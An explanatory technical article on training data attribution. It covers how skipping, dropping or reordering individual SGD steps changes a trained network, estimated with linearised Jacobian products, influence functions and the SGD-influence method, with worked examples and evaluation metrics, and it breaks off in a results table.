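# Estimating the effect of skipping or reordering training steps with linearised training dynamics

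## What it means to skip or reorder a training step

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the data it learned from. Most research in the field examines how the model would differ if a given example had never been in the dataset. A narrower question concerns the individual steps of training. A neural network learns through a long sequence of small updates, each based on a batch of examples, and the question is how the finished network would differ if a single update had been skipped or had happened later. Retraining the network would answer this, but it is rarely practical for large networks, so researchers estimate the answer from records of the original run.

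### The update and the Hessian

The parameters of a network are the numbers, anywhere from hundreds to many billions, that determine its output. The symbol θ stands for the whole list. The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on an example z, such as a labelled image or a stretch of text. The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ) lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a batch of examples at each step, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, write the update in its usual form:

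θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (ηₜ / |Bₜ|) · Σ ∇ℓ(z, θₜ), with the sum over the examples z in batch Bₜ

Here |Bₜ| is the number of examples in the batch and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

Skipping a training step also changes every later step, because each later gradient is computed at slightly different parameter values. If the parameters shift by a small amount δ, the gradient shifts by roughly Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

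A network with one parameter shows the effect of skipping or reordering a step. Let θ start at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. Batch A has the loss ½(θ − 1)² and batch B the loss ½(θ + 1)², so their gradients are θ − 1 and θ + 1, and both Hessians equal 1. Training on A and then B takes θ from 0 to 0.5 and then to −0.25. Reversing the order takes θ to −0.5 and then to +0.25. Skipping A and training only on B takes θ from 0 to −0.5. The runs with and without A are 0.5 apart just after the skipped step. Training on B halves this gap to 0.25, because B's gradient is larger for the run further from B's minimum. In a real network, a product of matrices, one for each later step, replaces this factor of one half.

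The reference run is the one that actually took place, and the counterfactual run is the altered one. An effect is the counterfactual value minus the reference value. Skipping A has an effect of −0.25 on the parameter. If skipping a step has a positive effect on the loss, that step had lowered the loss in the reference run.

### Four counterfactual runs

"Skipping a step" can mean several different things, and published methods do not all estimate the same one.

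The smallest change is to drop one example from one update. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, call the resulting change in loss the trajectory-specific leave-one-out, or TSLOO:

TSLOO = ℓ(z_val, θ′_T) − ℓ(z_val, θ_T)

T is the number of steps, z_val is the example used to measure the loss, and θ′_T is the parameters training would have ended with if that one batch had not included the dropped example. The starting parameters, the other batches and the learning rates stay the same. If the example appears again in a later epoch, training uses it as usual.

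One can also skip a whole update. In the definition that Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, give, everything the optimizer carries from step to step passes across the skipped step unchanged. Their definition extends to sets of steps, up to an entire stage of training such as fine-tuning. This is not quite the same as feeding the optimizer a gradient of zero. Many optimizers use momentum, a decaying sum of earlier gradients, and momentum would go on moving the parameters even if the current batch contributed nothing. (Zhang and colleagues also subtract the other way round, observed minus counterfactual, so their scores have the opposite sign.)

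A third possibility is to drop an example from every epoch, which comes closest to training on a dataset that never contained it. Hara and colleagues define a "counterfactual SGD" that leaves the example out wherever it would have appeared. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) expresses the same change by giving every example a weight and setting that example's weight to 0 throughout training. Large language models are often trained for a single epoch, in which case dropping an example from one update is the same as dropping it everywhere.

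Reordering training steps keeps every batch but changes when batches are used. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same initial parameters and the same batches, and changes only the order of the batches. Moving even one batch can shift many others. For example, moving the batch at step 100 to step 500 makes 400 other batches occur one step earlier.

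By convention, a dropped example usually contributes zero to the batch average while the denominator stays the same. Hara and colleagues remove one term from the sum and still divide by the original |Bₜ|. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, also keep the batch size fixed. They give the example a weight of 1 + ε, where ε = −1 removes it and values between −1 and 0 reduce its weight. If the denominator shrank too, each of the seven examples left in a batch of eight would rise in weight from 1/8 to 1/7, and the measured effect would combine removing one example with giving the others more weight. The later batches must also stay the same, so the program can't fill the gap with the next example in line, which would change every batch after it. In the retraining experiments of *LoRIF* (2026), a removal cuts the batch from eight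 examples to seven and doesn't change the later batches.

### Retraining as the ground truth

One can carry out the counterfactual run by starting from the same parameters, replaying the same batches with the one change, and training to the end. Any estimate is a prediction of that run's outcome. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did the experiment at a small scale, replacing a piece of data rather than dropping it. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, from scratch on web text, using eight random seeds (a seed fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data). At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one row of a 256-row batch with a text containing a chosen passage of 194 tokens (word fragments). Twin runs kept the original row, and the weights of each pair were bit-for-bit identical at step 199.

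Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of two fluent passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other. The differences for the two passages were 0.039 and 0.044 nats (a unit of loss), in the same direction for all eight seeds. By the final step, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference for either passage, though for one of them the experiment could not have detected a difference smaller than 0.079 nats. At the end of training, the distance between the weights of an altered run and its twin was still up to 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds. A change to one step can therefore move the parameters a long way while barely changing the loss, so any estimator of the loss effect has to predict a small quantity.

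Learning about three texts at one step took 32 full training runs. The *LoRIF* experiments needed 2,550 runs to measure 50 removals over 50 seeds, with a training set of only 1,024 sequences. Measuring the effect of every example exactly takes one rerun per example, which Hara and colleagues already consider demanding at around a hundred examples. Testing every order takes even more runs, because T batches have T! possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten batches.

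Retraining is not exact either. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, point out that rounding errors and the non-deterministic behaviour of graphics processors affect a retrained model just as they affect an estimate. They found that these effects were small compared with the other errors in the estimates they studied.

### One specific run or the average run

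A retrained model with a new seed differs from the old one even when the data are identical. That leaves two things one might want to predict: how this particular model would have turned out, or how models trained this way turn out on average. Ilyas and Engstrom separate them by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ of the model's output f:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

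The average is over seeds. A better method can shrink the first term, which is the gap between the prediction and the average output. The second term is the spread of the outputs, which no method that uses only the data can reduce. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice. This removes the spread and makes perfect prediction possible in principle, but only for that one run.

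The effect of a single example tends to vary widely between training runs. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports that the standard deviation of an example's true effect across runs is often greater than its average size. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues saw the consequence when they ranked blocks of training text by estimated effect in small language models learning arithmetic. Over short stretches of training, the estimates predicted the results of retraining well within the same run. But between runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks were almost unrelated, with correlations from −0.01 to +0.09. Broader patterns, such as the model's sensitivity to worked examples as a category, did carry over between runs.

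TSLOO, skipped updates and moved batches are all defined within a single training run, since step 200 uses different data under another seed. An estimate for one step therefore describes that run, and may be a poor guide to how useful the data would be to the next model unless one averages estimates over several seeds.

### Scoring an estimate

Researchers mostly judge these methods by whether they put examples in the right order. Suppose that retraining gives the true effects of dropping four examples, and a method supplies estimates:

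| Example | True effect on loss | Estimated effect | True rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.008 | +0.080 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | +0.003 | +0.005 | 2 | 3 |
| R | +0.001 | +0.020 | 3 | 2 |
| S | −0.004 | −0.060 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank for each of the n examples. Here Q and R are each off by one rank, so the result is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's tau instead compares the order of each pair of examples. The method orders five of the six pairs correctly and one wrongly, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Both measures run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one, and they can differ noticeably on the same data. Neither is affected by the sizes of the estimates, which in the table are mostly ten or more times too large.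 This may not matter to a user who only wants to find the most harmful examples, but someone who wants to know how much the loss would change has to check the sizes separately.

Hara and colleagues used Kendall's tau, and Deng and colleagues computed Spearman's correlation with TSLOO values from retraining. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more common test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). One draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each and records its output on a test example. The method being tested predicts the output for each subset by summing its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predictions and outputs across the subsets, averaged over test examples. According to Park and colleagues, the test takes 100 to 500 trained models. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained on each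 5 to 100 times.

The repeats matter because the standard LDS tests how well a method predicts the output averaged over training runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that with R retrainings per subset, noise divides the correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of the variance between seeds to the variance between subsets. (The formula holds for ordinary correlation; rank correlation behaves much the same.) The paper's median estimate of λ was 3.43 for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task. On the image task, even a perfect predictor of the average output would score just under 0.5 with one retraining per subset and about 0.77 with five, so a low LDS can come from noise in the test as well as from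 a poor method.

The score also assumes that effects add up. In one experiment in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), a nonlinear predictor's direct forecasts for sets of training groups had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the outcomes, while sums of its scores for the individual groups had a rank correlation of 0.386. The standard LDS removes many examples from all of training, while TSLOO removes one example from one step, so a score of 0.8 on one test does not imply a similar score on the other.

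### The influence function and the missing time step

The best-known shortcut to retraining predates the methods that follow individual steps. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the influence function from robust statistics into modern machine learning. It estimates the effect of removing example z on the loss at a test example as

(1/N) · ∇ℓ(z_test, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

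where θ* minimises the average loss over all N training examples and H is the Hessian of that average at θ*. The reasoning is mechanical. At the minimum the gradients of all the examples cancel. Taking z away leaves a small net pull, H⁻¹ converts the pull into the distance the parameters must travel before the remaining examples balance again, and the test gradient converts that distance into a change in loss.

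The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that there is only one minimum. These assumptions are reasonable for logistic regression on handwritten digits, where Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched retraining. But neural networks have many optima, and training usually stops at a point that is neither optimal nor even stationary, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains. H may then have no inverse. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that influence functions for neural networks often match leave-one-out retraining poorly.

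The lack of convexity may not be the main problem with influence functions. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues proved that if H is invertible at a stationary point, a slightly altered loss has a stationary point nearby, and the formula approximates it even without convexity. They could not guarantee that retraining would end up there, because the formula ignores the path that training takes.

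The influence function cannot distinguish between single steps, because every quantity in its formula comes from the end of training. As Wang and colleagues note, two copies of the same example receive the same score even if one appeared at the start and the other near the end. Bae and colleagues describe a model trained first on one dataset and then on another. The influence function cannot separate the two stages, and it assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets even if the second stage has undone part of the first. This would not matter if training converged to a unique minimum, as the influence function assumes, because the run would then end in the same place whatever the order of its data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows that influence functions approximate step-by-step differentiation when training lasts long enough. But when a language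 model reads most of its data once and stops early, its final parameters still depend on the order, and distinguishing the effect of step 200 from that of step 9,000 requires the parameters, batches and learning rates of the steps in between.

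## How a change to one step is carried to the final parameters

Skipping a step shifts the parameters slightly, and every later update changes that shift. Methods that estimate the final effect without retraining calculate these changes one update at a time, using only quantities from the reference run.

### Deriving the estimate

Suppose training lasts T steps, numbered 0 to T − 1, and the counterfactual run skips step k. Let θₜ stand for the reference parameters just before step t, θ′ₜ for the counterfactual ones, and δₜ = θ′ₜ − θₜ for the change. Let gₜ(θ) be the average gradient of batch t at parameters θ. Up to step k the two runs are the same. The reference run then takes the step, while the counterfactual run stays where it is:

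θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ gₖ(θₖ)

θ′ₖ₊₁ = θₖ

Subtracting the reference line from the counterfactual line gives the initial change, δₖ₊₁ = ηₖ gₖ(θₖ).

At each later step t, both runs use the same batch and the same learning rate but compute the gradient at different parameters:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ gₜ(θₜ)

θ′ₜ₊₁ = θ′ₜ − ηₜ gₜ(θ′ₜ)

Subtracting again gives

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − ηₜ [gₜ(θₜ + δₜ) − gₜ(θₜ)]

This is still exact, but the bracket contains the gradient at the counterfactual parameters, which nobody knows without carrying out the counterfactual run. A first-order Taylor expansion removes the difficulty. For a small change, gₜ(θₜ + δₜ) is approximately gₜ(θₜ) + Hₜδₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of batch t's loss at the reference parameters. The two copies of gₜ(θₜ) cancel, which leaves

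δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηₜHₜ) δₜ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The matrix I − ηₜHₜ is the step Jacobian. Applying one step Jacobian for each remaining step gives the final change:

δ_T ≈ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₖ₊₁Hₖ₊₁) ηₖ gₖ

Hara and colleagues derived the estimate in this form for a single dropped example. The string of matrices is the Jacobian product, with the matrix for the last training step on the left. Reordering the matrices generally changes the product, so the effect of skipping step k depends on both which batches come after it and their order. If k is the last step, the product is empty and the change in the final parameters is exactly ηₖgₖ.

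Estimating the change in loss on a test example z_val requires one more linear approximation. The loss changes by roughly ∇ℓ(z_val, θ_T)ᵀ δ_T, the dot product of its gradient at the final parameters θ_T and the change in those parameters, δ_T.

Other interventions change only the vector on the right. Dropping one example z from the batch replaces ηₖgₖ with (ηₖ/|Bₖ|) ∇ℓ(z, θₖ). Halving the example's weight instead of dropping it halves the estimate, because the formula is linear in the initial change. Swapping two batches changes the gradient at two steps, and the Jacobians of the later steps carry both changes forward.

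The chain rule gives the same formula. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) write training as a chain of functions, sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, z), where s is the optimizer state and z is the choice to be varied, such as the weight of an example. The derivative of a chain of functions is the product of their derivatives, and for plain SGD the derivative of one update with respect to the parameters is I − ηH.

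This version also extends to other optimizers. Adam and its variant AdamW, which most large models use, keep running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Skipping a gradient changes both averages, so the state must include them along with the parameters, and the step Jacobian has three times as many rows and columns. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) points out that the derivative of a training process is a plain SGD product only if the optimizer is SGD. Deng and colleagues explain that the SGD derivation relies on the update being linear in the gradient. AdamW's update is not linear because it divides by the square root of the averaged squares.

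### What curvature does to the change

The curvature of the loss in a given direction is its second derivative along that direction. If the Hessian stayed the same throughout training, one could split the initial change into the Hessian's eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and follow each separately. In a direction with curvature σ, every step multiplies the change by 1 − ησ. With a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred steps have these results:

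| Curvature σ | Factor per step | Factor after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | −1.1 | 13,781 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 1.001 | 1.11 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 13,781 |

In directions of high curvature, later batches usually erase the change by pulling both runs towards the same place. Bae and colleagues describe training as forgetting whatever lay in these directions. In nearly flat directions, later batches do little to bring the runs back together, so a change made early in training can last to the end. Negative curvature, where the loss bends downwards like the top of a hill, pushes the runs further apart. Bae and colleagues name negative eigenvalues as a source of numerical instability in this kind of calculation.

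Very high curvature can also amplify a change. When σ exceeds 1/η, each update overshoots, so the change switches sign at every step. Above 2/η, the change also grows with each step.

In a real network, the Hessian differs from batch to batch and its eigenvectors rotate as the parameters move, so a change can shrink for a while and then grow. The change probably grew a good deal in Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 experiment, since replacing a single row moved the final weights of some models so far.

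### A run of three steps

A model with one parameter makes the calculation easy to check. The parameter starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and training has three steps, A, B and C:

| Step | Loss | Gradient | Curvature | Step Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (θ − 1)²/2 | θ − 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 2(θ − 2)² | 4(θ − 2) | 4 | 0.6 |
| C | θ² | 2θ | 2 | 0.8 |

At 0 the gradient of A is −1, so step A moves the parameter to 0.1. The gradient of B there is −7.6, so B moves the parameter to 0.86, and C then reduces it to 0.688. Without A, B moves the parameter from 0 to 0.8, and C then reduces it to 0.64. The true effect of skipping A is 0.64 − 0.688 = −0.048.

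The estimate multiplies the learning rate and gradient of A by the step Jacobians of B and C:

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 × (−1) = −0.048

The estimate does not use the step Jacobian of A, because the counterfactual run skips A. The estimate is exact because all the losses are quadratic. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so its gradient changes linearly with the displacement and the Taylor expansion omits no terms.

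### The error from changing curvature

Now let B have the loss (θ − 2)⁴/4, with gradient (θ − 2)³ and curvature 3(θ − 2)², which increases with distance from 2. In the reference run, the parameter goes from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.7859, then to 0.6287. Without A, it goes from 0 to 0.8 and then to 0.64, so the true effect of skipping A is +0.0113.

Skipping A lowered the final parameter when B was quadratic, but now raises it. Without A, the parameter is further from B's minimum when step B begins, and B's gradient is so much steeper there that the larger update more than makes up the difference.

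The estimate uses a curvature of 10.83, the value at the reference parameter 0.1. The step Jacobian of B is therefore 1 − 1.083 = −0.083, and the estimate is 0.1 × 0.8 × (−0.083) × (−1) = +0.0066. It has the right sign but is 41% too small. The average curvature between the two runs, from 0 to 0.1, is 11.41, which gives a correct factor of −0.141. This curvature is only about 5% higher than the one used in the estimate, but the error is large because the step Jacobian is the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

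Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, show exactly how such errors accumulate. Each step has a remainder, the part of the change that the linear approximation misses. The later step Jacobians carry this remainder forward just as they carry the change, and the total error is the sum of the remainders carried to the end. A stretch of training that amplifies changes will therefore also amplify earlier errors. Here the remainder at B is 0.0058, and C multiplies it by 0.8 to give 0.0046, which is the whole gap between the estimate and the true value. Hara and colleagues prove bounds on the accumulated error for SGD.

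The remainder grows roughly with the square of the change. If the counterfactual run reduces A's weight by a tenth instead of skipping A, the true effect is +0.00071 and the estimate is +0.00066. Making the change ten times smaller makes the error about a hundred times smaller, and the estimate is now only 6% too low.

Liu and Li tested this scaling on two image classifiers under AdamW. They replaced the gradient of one batch with a mixture of its own gradient and another batch's, then trained both versions on the same later batches for up to 12 steps. In a network of 855,050 parameters with smooth activation functions, the error grew as the size of the change to the power 2.00 at every horizon. In a ReLU network of 94,538 parameters, the power was 2.02 after one step but fell to 1.12 after twelve. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so the gradient can jump when a small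 change switches the unit on or off, and the Hessian does not capture this jump. With a power close to 1, making the change smaller hardly reduces the relative error, so the squared rule is unreliable for ReLU networks over more than a few steps.

### Leaving the product out

Some attribution methods omit the Jacobian product and compare gradients at the steps where the examples appeared. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) uses this approach to choose training data. It gives the continuous-time version of the product but leaves it out because it would take too much computation. Omitting the product amounts to treating every later Hessian as zero, so a change to the parameters at one step reaches the end of training unaltered.

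In the three-step run, this would give an estimate of −0.1 for the effect of skipping A. The true value is −0.048 with the quadratic B and +0.0113 with the quartic B, so the estimate would have the wrong sign in the quartic case. Bae and colleagues tested the zero-Hessian shortcut used by an earlier method, HYDRA, and concluded that an accurate Hessian matters for predicting the results of retraining.

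Liu and Li's experiments suggest that the loss of accuracy is moderate over short horizons. They ranked candidate batches by the largest change in loss that each would cause over the next 12 steps. The full calculation had a rank correlation with the truth of 0.89 for the ReLU network and 0.76 for the smooth one. Without propagation, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.67. The omitted factors can accumulate much more over thousands of steps, as the curvature table shows.

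### Forward and backward accumulation

One can multiply out the formula from either end. Forward accumulation starts with the initial change and applies the step Jacobians in training order. In the quadratic version of the three-step run, skipping A gives a change of −0.1, which B shrinks to −0.06 and C then shrinks to −0.048. The result is the change in every parameter, so a single pass is enough to predict any number of outputs. One can also evaluate the test loss at θ_T + δ_T instead of approximating it with its gradient. However, each skipped step requires its own pass.

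Backward accumulation starts with u, the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters, and goes back through training, replacing u with (I − ηₜHₜ)u at each step t. (For an optimizer such as AdamW, whose step Jacobian is not symmetric, the update uses the Jacobian's transpose.) Just before the pass goes back through step t, u measures how sensitive the final loss is to a small change in the parameters immediately after that step. Its inner product with ηₜgₜ is therefore the estimated effect of skipping step t. A single pass gives these estimates for every step, but for only one output.

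Take A's own loss, (θ − 1)²/2, as the test loss for the quadratic run. Its gradient at 0.688 is −0.312, and the backward pass runs as follows:

| Skipped step | u | η × gradient | Estimated effect on loss | True effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −0.312 | +0.172 | −0.0537 | −0.0389 |
| B | −0.2496 | −0.76 | +0.1897 | +0.3745 |
| A | −0.1498 | −0.1 | +0.0150 | +0.0161 |

The estimates rank the three steps correctly, but the estimate for B is only about half the true effect. This error comes entirely from approximating the test loss by a straight line, as the Jacobian product predicts the final parameter exactly in all three cases. Skipping B moves the final parameter by 0.608, far enough for the curvature of the loss to matter, while skipping A moves it by only 0.048.

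Whether forward or backward accumulation takes less computation depends on the number of changes and outputs being studied. Finding the effect of each of a million training examples on the average validation loss takes one pass with backward accumulation, but up to a million with forward accumulation. Finding the effect of one skipped batch on each of ten thousand test questions takes one pass with forward accumulation, but up to ten thousand with backward accumulation.

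Forward accumulation has the advantage in memory use. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) analyses the memory use of both directions for a general optimizer. Forward accumulation can run alongside training and overwrite each state once the next one is ready, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. It also gives the effect at every intermediate step. Backward accumulation can't begin until training has finished, and it then needs the states in reverse order. Storing them all takes memory proportional to the number of steps.

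### Multiplying by a Hessian without forming it

Both directions only ever apply a step Jacobian to a vector. Since (I − ηH)v = v − ηHv, the task reduces to computing a Hessian-vector product, Hv. Barak Pearlmutter showed in 1994 that this doesn't require the Hessian itself:

Hv = ∇(∇L · v)

To multiply the Hessian of the loss L by a fixed vector v, one can compute the gradient of L, take its inner product with v, and differentiate the result with respect to the parameters. For example, if L = a²b, with parameters a and b, and v = (1, 3), the gradient of L is (2ab, a²) and its inner product with v is 2ab + 3a². The gradient of this expression is (2b + 6a, 2a). Writing out the full Hessian and multiplying it by v gives the same answer, but with a billion parameters only the first method is possible.

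Automatic differentiation software, which deep learning already uses to compute gradients, can do this calculation in several ways. Its forward mode multiplies a Jacobian by a vector on the right, and its reverse mode multiplies it by a vector on the left. Reverse mode is the usual choice for gradients because it computes the whole gradient of a single number in one pass, but it has to store the computation's intermediate values. The two-gradient recipe above applies reverse mode twice. Alternatively, one can apply forward mode to the program that computes the gradient. This computes how the gradient changes as the parameters move along v, and it avoids storing the intermediate values of the gradient calculation.

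When differentiating through training, backward accumulation multiplies the Hessian by u on the left, and standard code does this by applying reverse mode twice. Because the Hessian is symmetric, multiplying by u on the right gives the same numbers, and code can do this by combining forward and reverse mode. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) tested this change in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* and found that the rewritten programs used less than a tenth of the memory and up to 25% less time.

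A Hessian-vector product takes a few times as long to compute as a gradient. *Why HVP, not full H*, a software guide, says it takes about one extra backward pass. A 2024 benchmark in ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, timed Hessian-vector products on the image network ResNet34 and two transformers. With the JAX library, they took two to three times as long as a gradient. With PyTorch, they took four to five times as long on the two transformers, possibly because the relevant functions were new and didn't yet work with PyTorch's compiler.

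These timings mean that forward accumulation is seldom faster than retraining for a single skipped step. Retraining from that step requires one gradient per remaining step, while forward accumulation requires a Hessian-vector product, which takes longer to compute. Going backward saves computation over retraining because a few training runs' worth of computation covers every step at once.

### The cost for a billion parameters

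A 32-bit number takes up 4 bytes, so the memory needed for a model with a billion parameters is easy to work out:

| Object | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, a gradient or the change δ | 10⁹ | 4 GB |
| One Adam state (parameters and two running averages) | 3 × 10⁹ | 12 GB |
| One full Jacobian for SGD | 10¹⁸ | 4 exabytes |
| Parameters at each of 100,000 steps | 10¹⁴ | 400 terabytes |
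| Adam states at each of 100,000 steps | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 petabytes |

Storing the Jacobian for the parameters alone would take 4 exabytes (4 billion gigabytes), and the Jacobian for the full Adam state would take nine times as much. Hessian-vector products avoid storing the Jacobian, because they work with 4 GB vectors. However, backward accumulation still needs the reference parameters at every step to evaluate the Hessians and gradients. The saved states take 1.2 petabytes, about 100,000 times the size of the state that training itself keeps.

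Storing the states takes less space than the most direct approach, which is to apply automatic differentiation software to the whole of training as a single program. The software would then store the intermediate result of every operation in every step. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this would take terabytes even for a toy network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Differentiating one step at a time means that only the states between steps have to stay in storage.

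When Bae and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, the largest model they knew of whose training had been differentiated through exactly had 300,000 parameters. Saving 100,000 copies of those parameters takes only 120 GB. Engstrom and colleagues have since done this for models with billions of parameters by saving a few checkpoints and recomputing the states between them.

### Origins in hyperparameter optimisation

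Researchers developed backward differentiation through training to tune hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. The usual search methods train a model with one set of values, measure the validation loss and try another set, which becomes impractical beyond about 10 to 20 hyperparameters. A gradient would show how to adjust all of them at once.

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, computed such gradients through entire training runs. They credit the idea to Bengio (2000) and Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014), and credit Domke (2012) with applying it to small problems. Domke stored every parameter vector, which Maclaurin and colleagues considered unmanageable for a network with 1 GB of parameters and tens of thousands of updates. They therefore looked for a way to run training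 backwards and recover each state from the one after it.

Plain SGD doesn't allow this directly. Undoing an update means adding back the gradient at the earlier parameters, which are the very thing one is trying to find. SGD with momentum also keeps a velocity v and moves the parameters along it:

vₜ₊₁ = γvₜ − (1 − γ)gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜvₜ₊₁

In exact arithmetic, every step of training with momentum can be reversed. Given the later velocity vₜ₊₁ and parameters θₜ₊₁, one subtracts ηₜvₜ₊₁ from θₜ₊₁ to recover θₜ, computes the gradient at θₜ, and solves the velocity equation for vₜ. On a computer this fails badly, because multiplying the velocity by a decay factor γ below 1 discards some of its last digits, and repeatedly dividing by γ on the way back magnifies the resulting errors exponentially.

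Maclaurin and colleagues solved this by storing the lost digits. At a decay of 0.9, each update discards about 0.15 bits per parameter on average, so storing them takes about 1/200 of the memory needed to store every parameter in full at 32 bits. For a billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 steps, that would be roughly 2 terabytes instead of 400.

Maclaurin and colleagues came close to studying individual steps in their experiments. In one, they tuned 800 learning rates for a small network, with separate values for the weights and biases of each of four layers at each of 100 steps. In plain SGD, skipping step k is the same as setting its learning rate to 0. The derivative of the final loss with respect to ηₖ is −uᵀgₖ. Multiplying it by the change in the learning rate, −ηₖ, gives ηₖuᵀgₖ, which is the backward estimate for skipping the step. With momentum, setting the learning rate to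 0 differs from skipping the step, because the batch's gradient still enters the velocity. In another experiment, they treated the training data as hyperparameters and optimised the pixels of ten training images, starting from blanks.

Franceschi and colleagues moved closer still to data attribution in 2017 by giving each of 5,000 MNIST training images its own weight. They corrupted the labels of half the images, then used backward accumulation to adjust these weights to reduce the validation loss. The procedure could identify mislabelled images. It doesn't need reversible updates and applies to any optimizer with smooth steps. Two years later, Hara and colleagues used the same kind of backward recursion to predict the effect of leaving out a training example.

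Engstrom and colleagues call all derivatives of this kind metagradients. A tuning procedure can take a small step, then compute a new metagradient and adjust its direction, whereas an attribution method extrapolates once, all the way from including an example to leaving it out.

Even an exactly computed metagradient can be useless for either purpose. Maclaurin and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers for 50 steps at a range of learning rates and plotted the final loss. At low rates the curve was smooth and its slope was informative. At high rates training became chaotic, and the slope at one rate was little help in predicting the loss at nearby rates. Engstrom and colleagues found the same problem in standard modern training routines, where metagradients were often plus or minus infinity.

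## SGD-influence: retracing every step of a small network's training

Hara and colleagues were the first to use the Jacobian product to predict the effect of leaving out a training example. They wanted to help people without machine learning expertise clean a dataset by identifying the examples that make the trained model worse. They defined SGD-influence as the difference between the parameters of the counterfactual run, which omits the example from every epoch, and those of the reference run. The name now also refers to their method for estimating that difference. Deng and colleagues trace the idea of TSLOO to this work.

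### The algorithm

At each step of training, the program stores the list of examples in the batch, the learning rate and the parameters. After training, it works backward through the steps, starting with a query vector u. This is usually the gradient of the average loss on a validation set, but it could be the gradient of a single prediction. At each step t, the program takes the inner product of u with the gradient of each example in the batch, multiplies it by ηₜ/|Bₜ| and adds the result to that example's running total. It then replaces u with u − ηₜHₜu and moves to the previous step.

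An example that appears in ten epochs receives ten additions, and their total estimates the effect of dropping it from all ten. If the total is negative, removing the example should lower the validation loss, so it is a candidate for removal.

The backward pass takes O(TMδ) time, where T is the number of steps, M is the largest batch size and δ is the time to compute one gradient. Training takes time of the same order.

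### Accuracy against retraining

To find the true effects, Hara and colleagues used models small enough to retrain many thousands of times. They chose three binary classification tasks: census records from the Adult dataset, newsgroup posts about PC or Mac hardware, and handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST. For each task they drew 200 training examples and trained a logistic regression and a network with two layers of eight ReLU units. They then did a counterfactual run for each example with each model. They repeated this for 100 random draws, for a total of 120,000 counterfactual runs across the three tasks and two models.

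They scored the estimates in two ways. Kendall's tau compares the true and estimated rankings of all 200 examples. The Jaccard index compares only the true and estimated sets of the 20 most important examples, the ten with the largest positive effects and the ten with the largest negative. It is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either.

| Task | Model | Tau, SGD-influence | Tau, influence function | Jaccard, SGD-influence | Jaccard, influence function |
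|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
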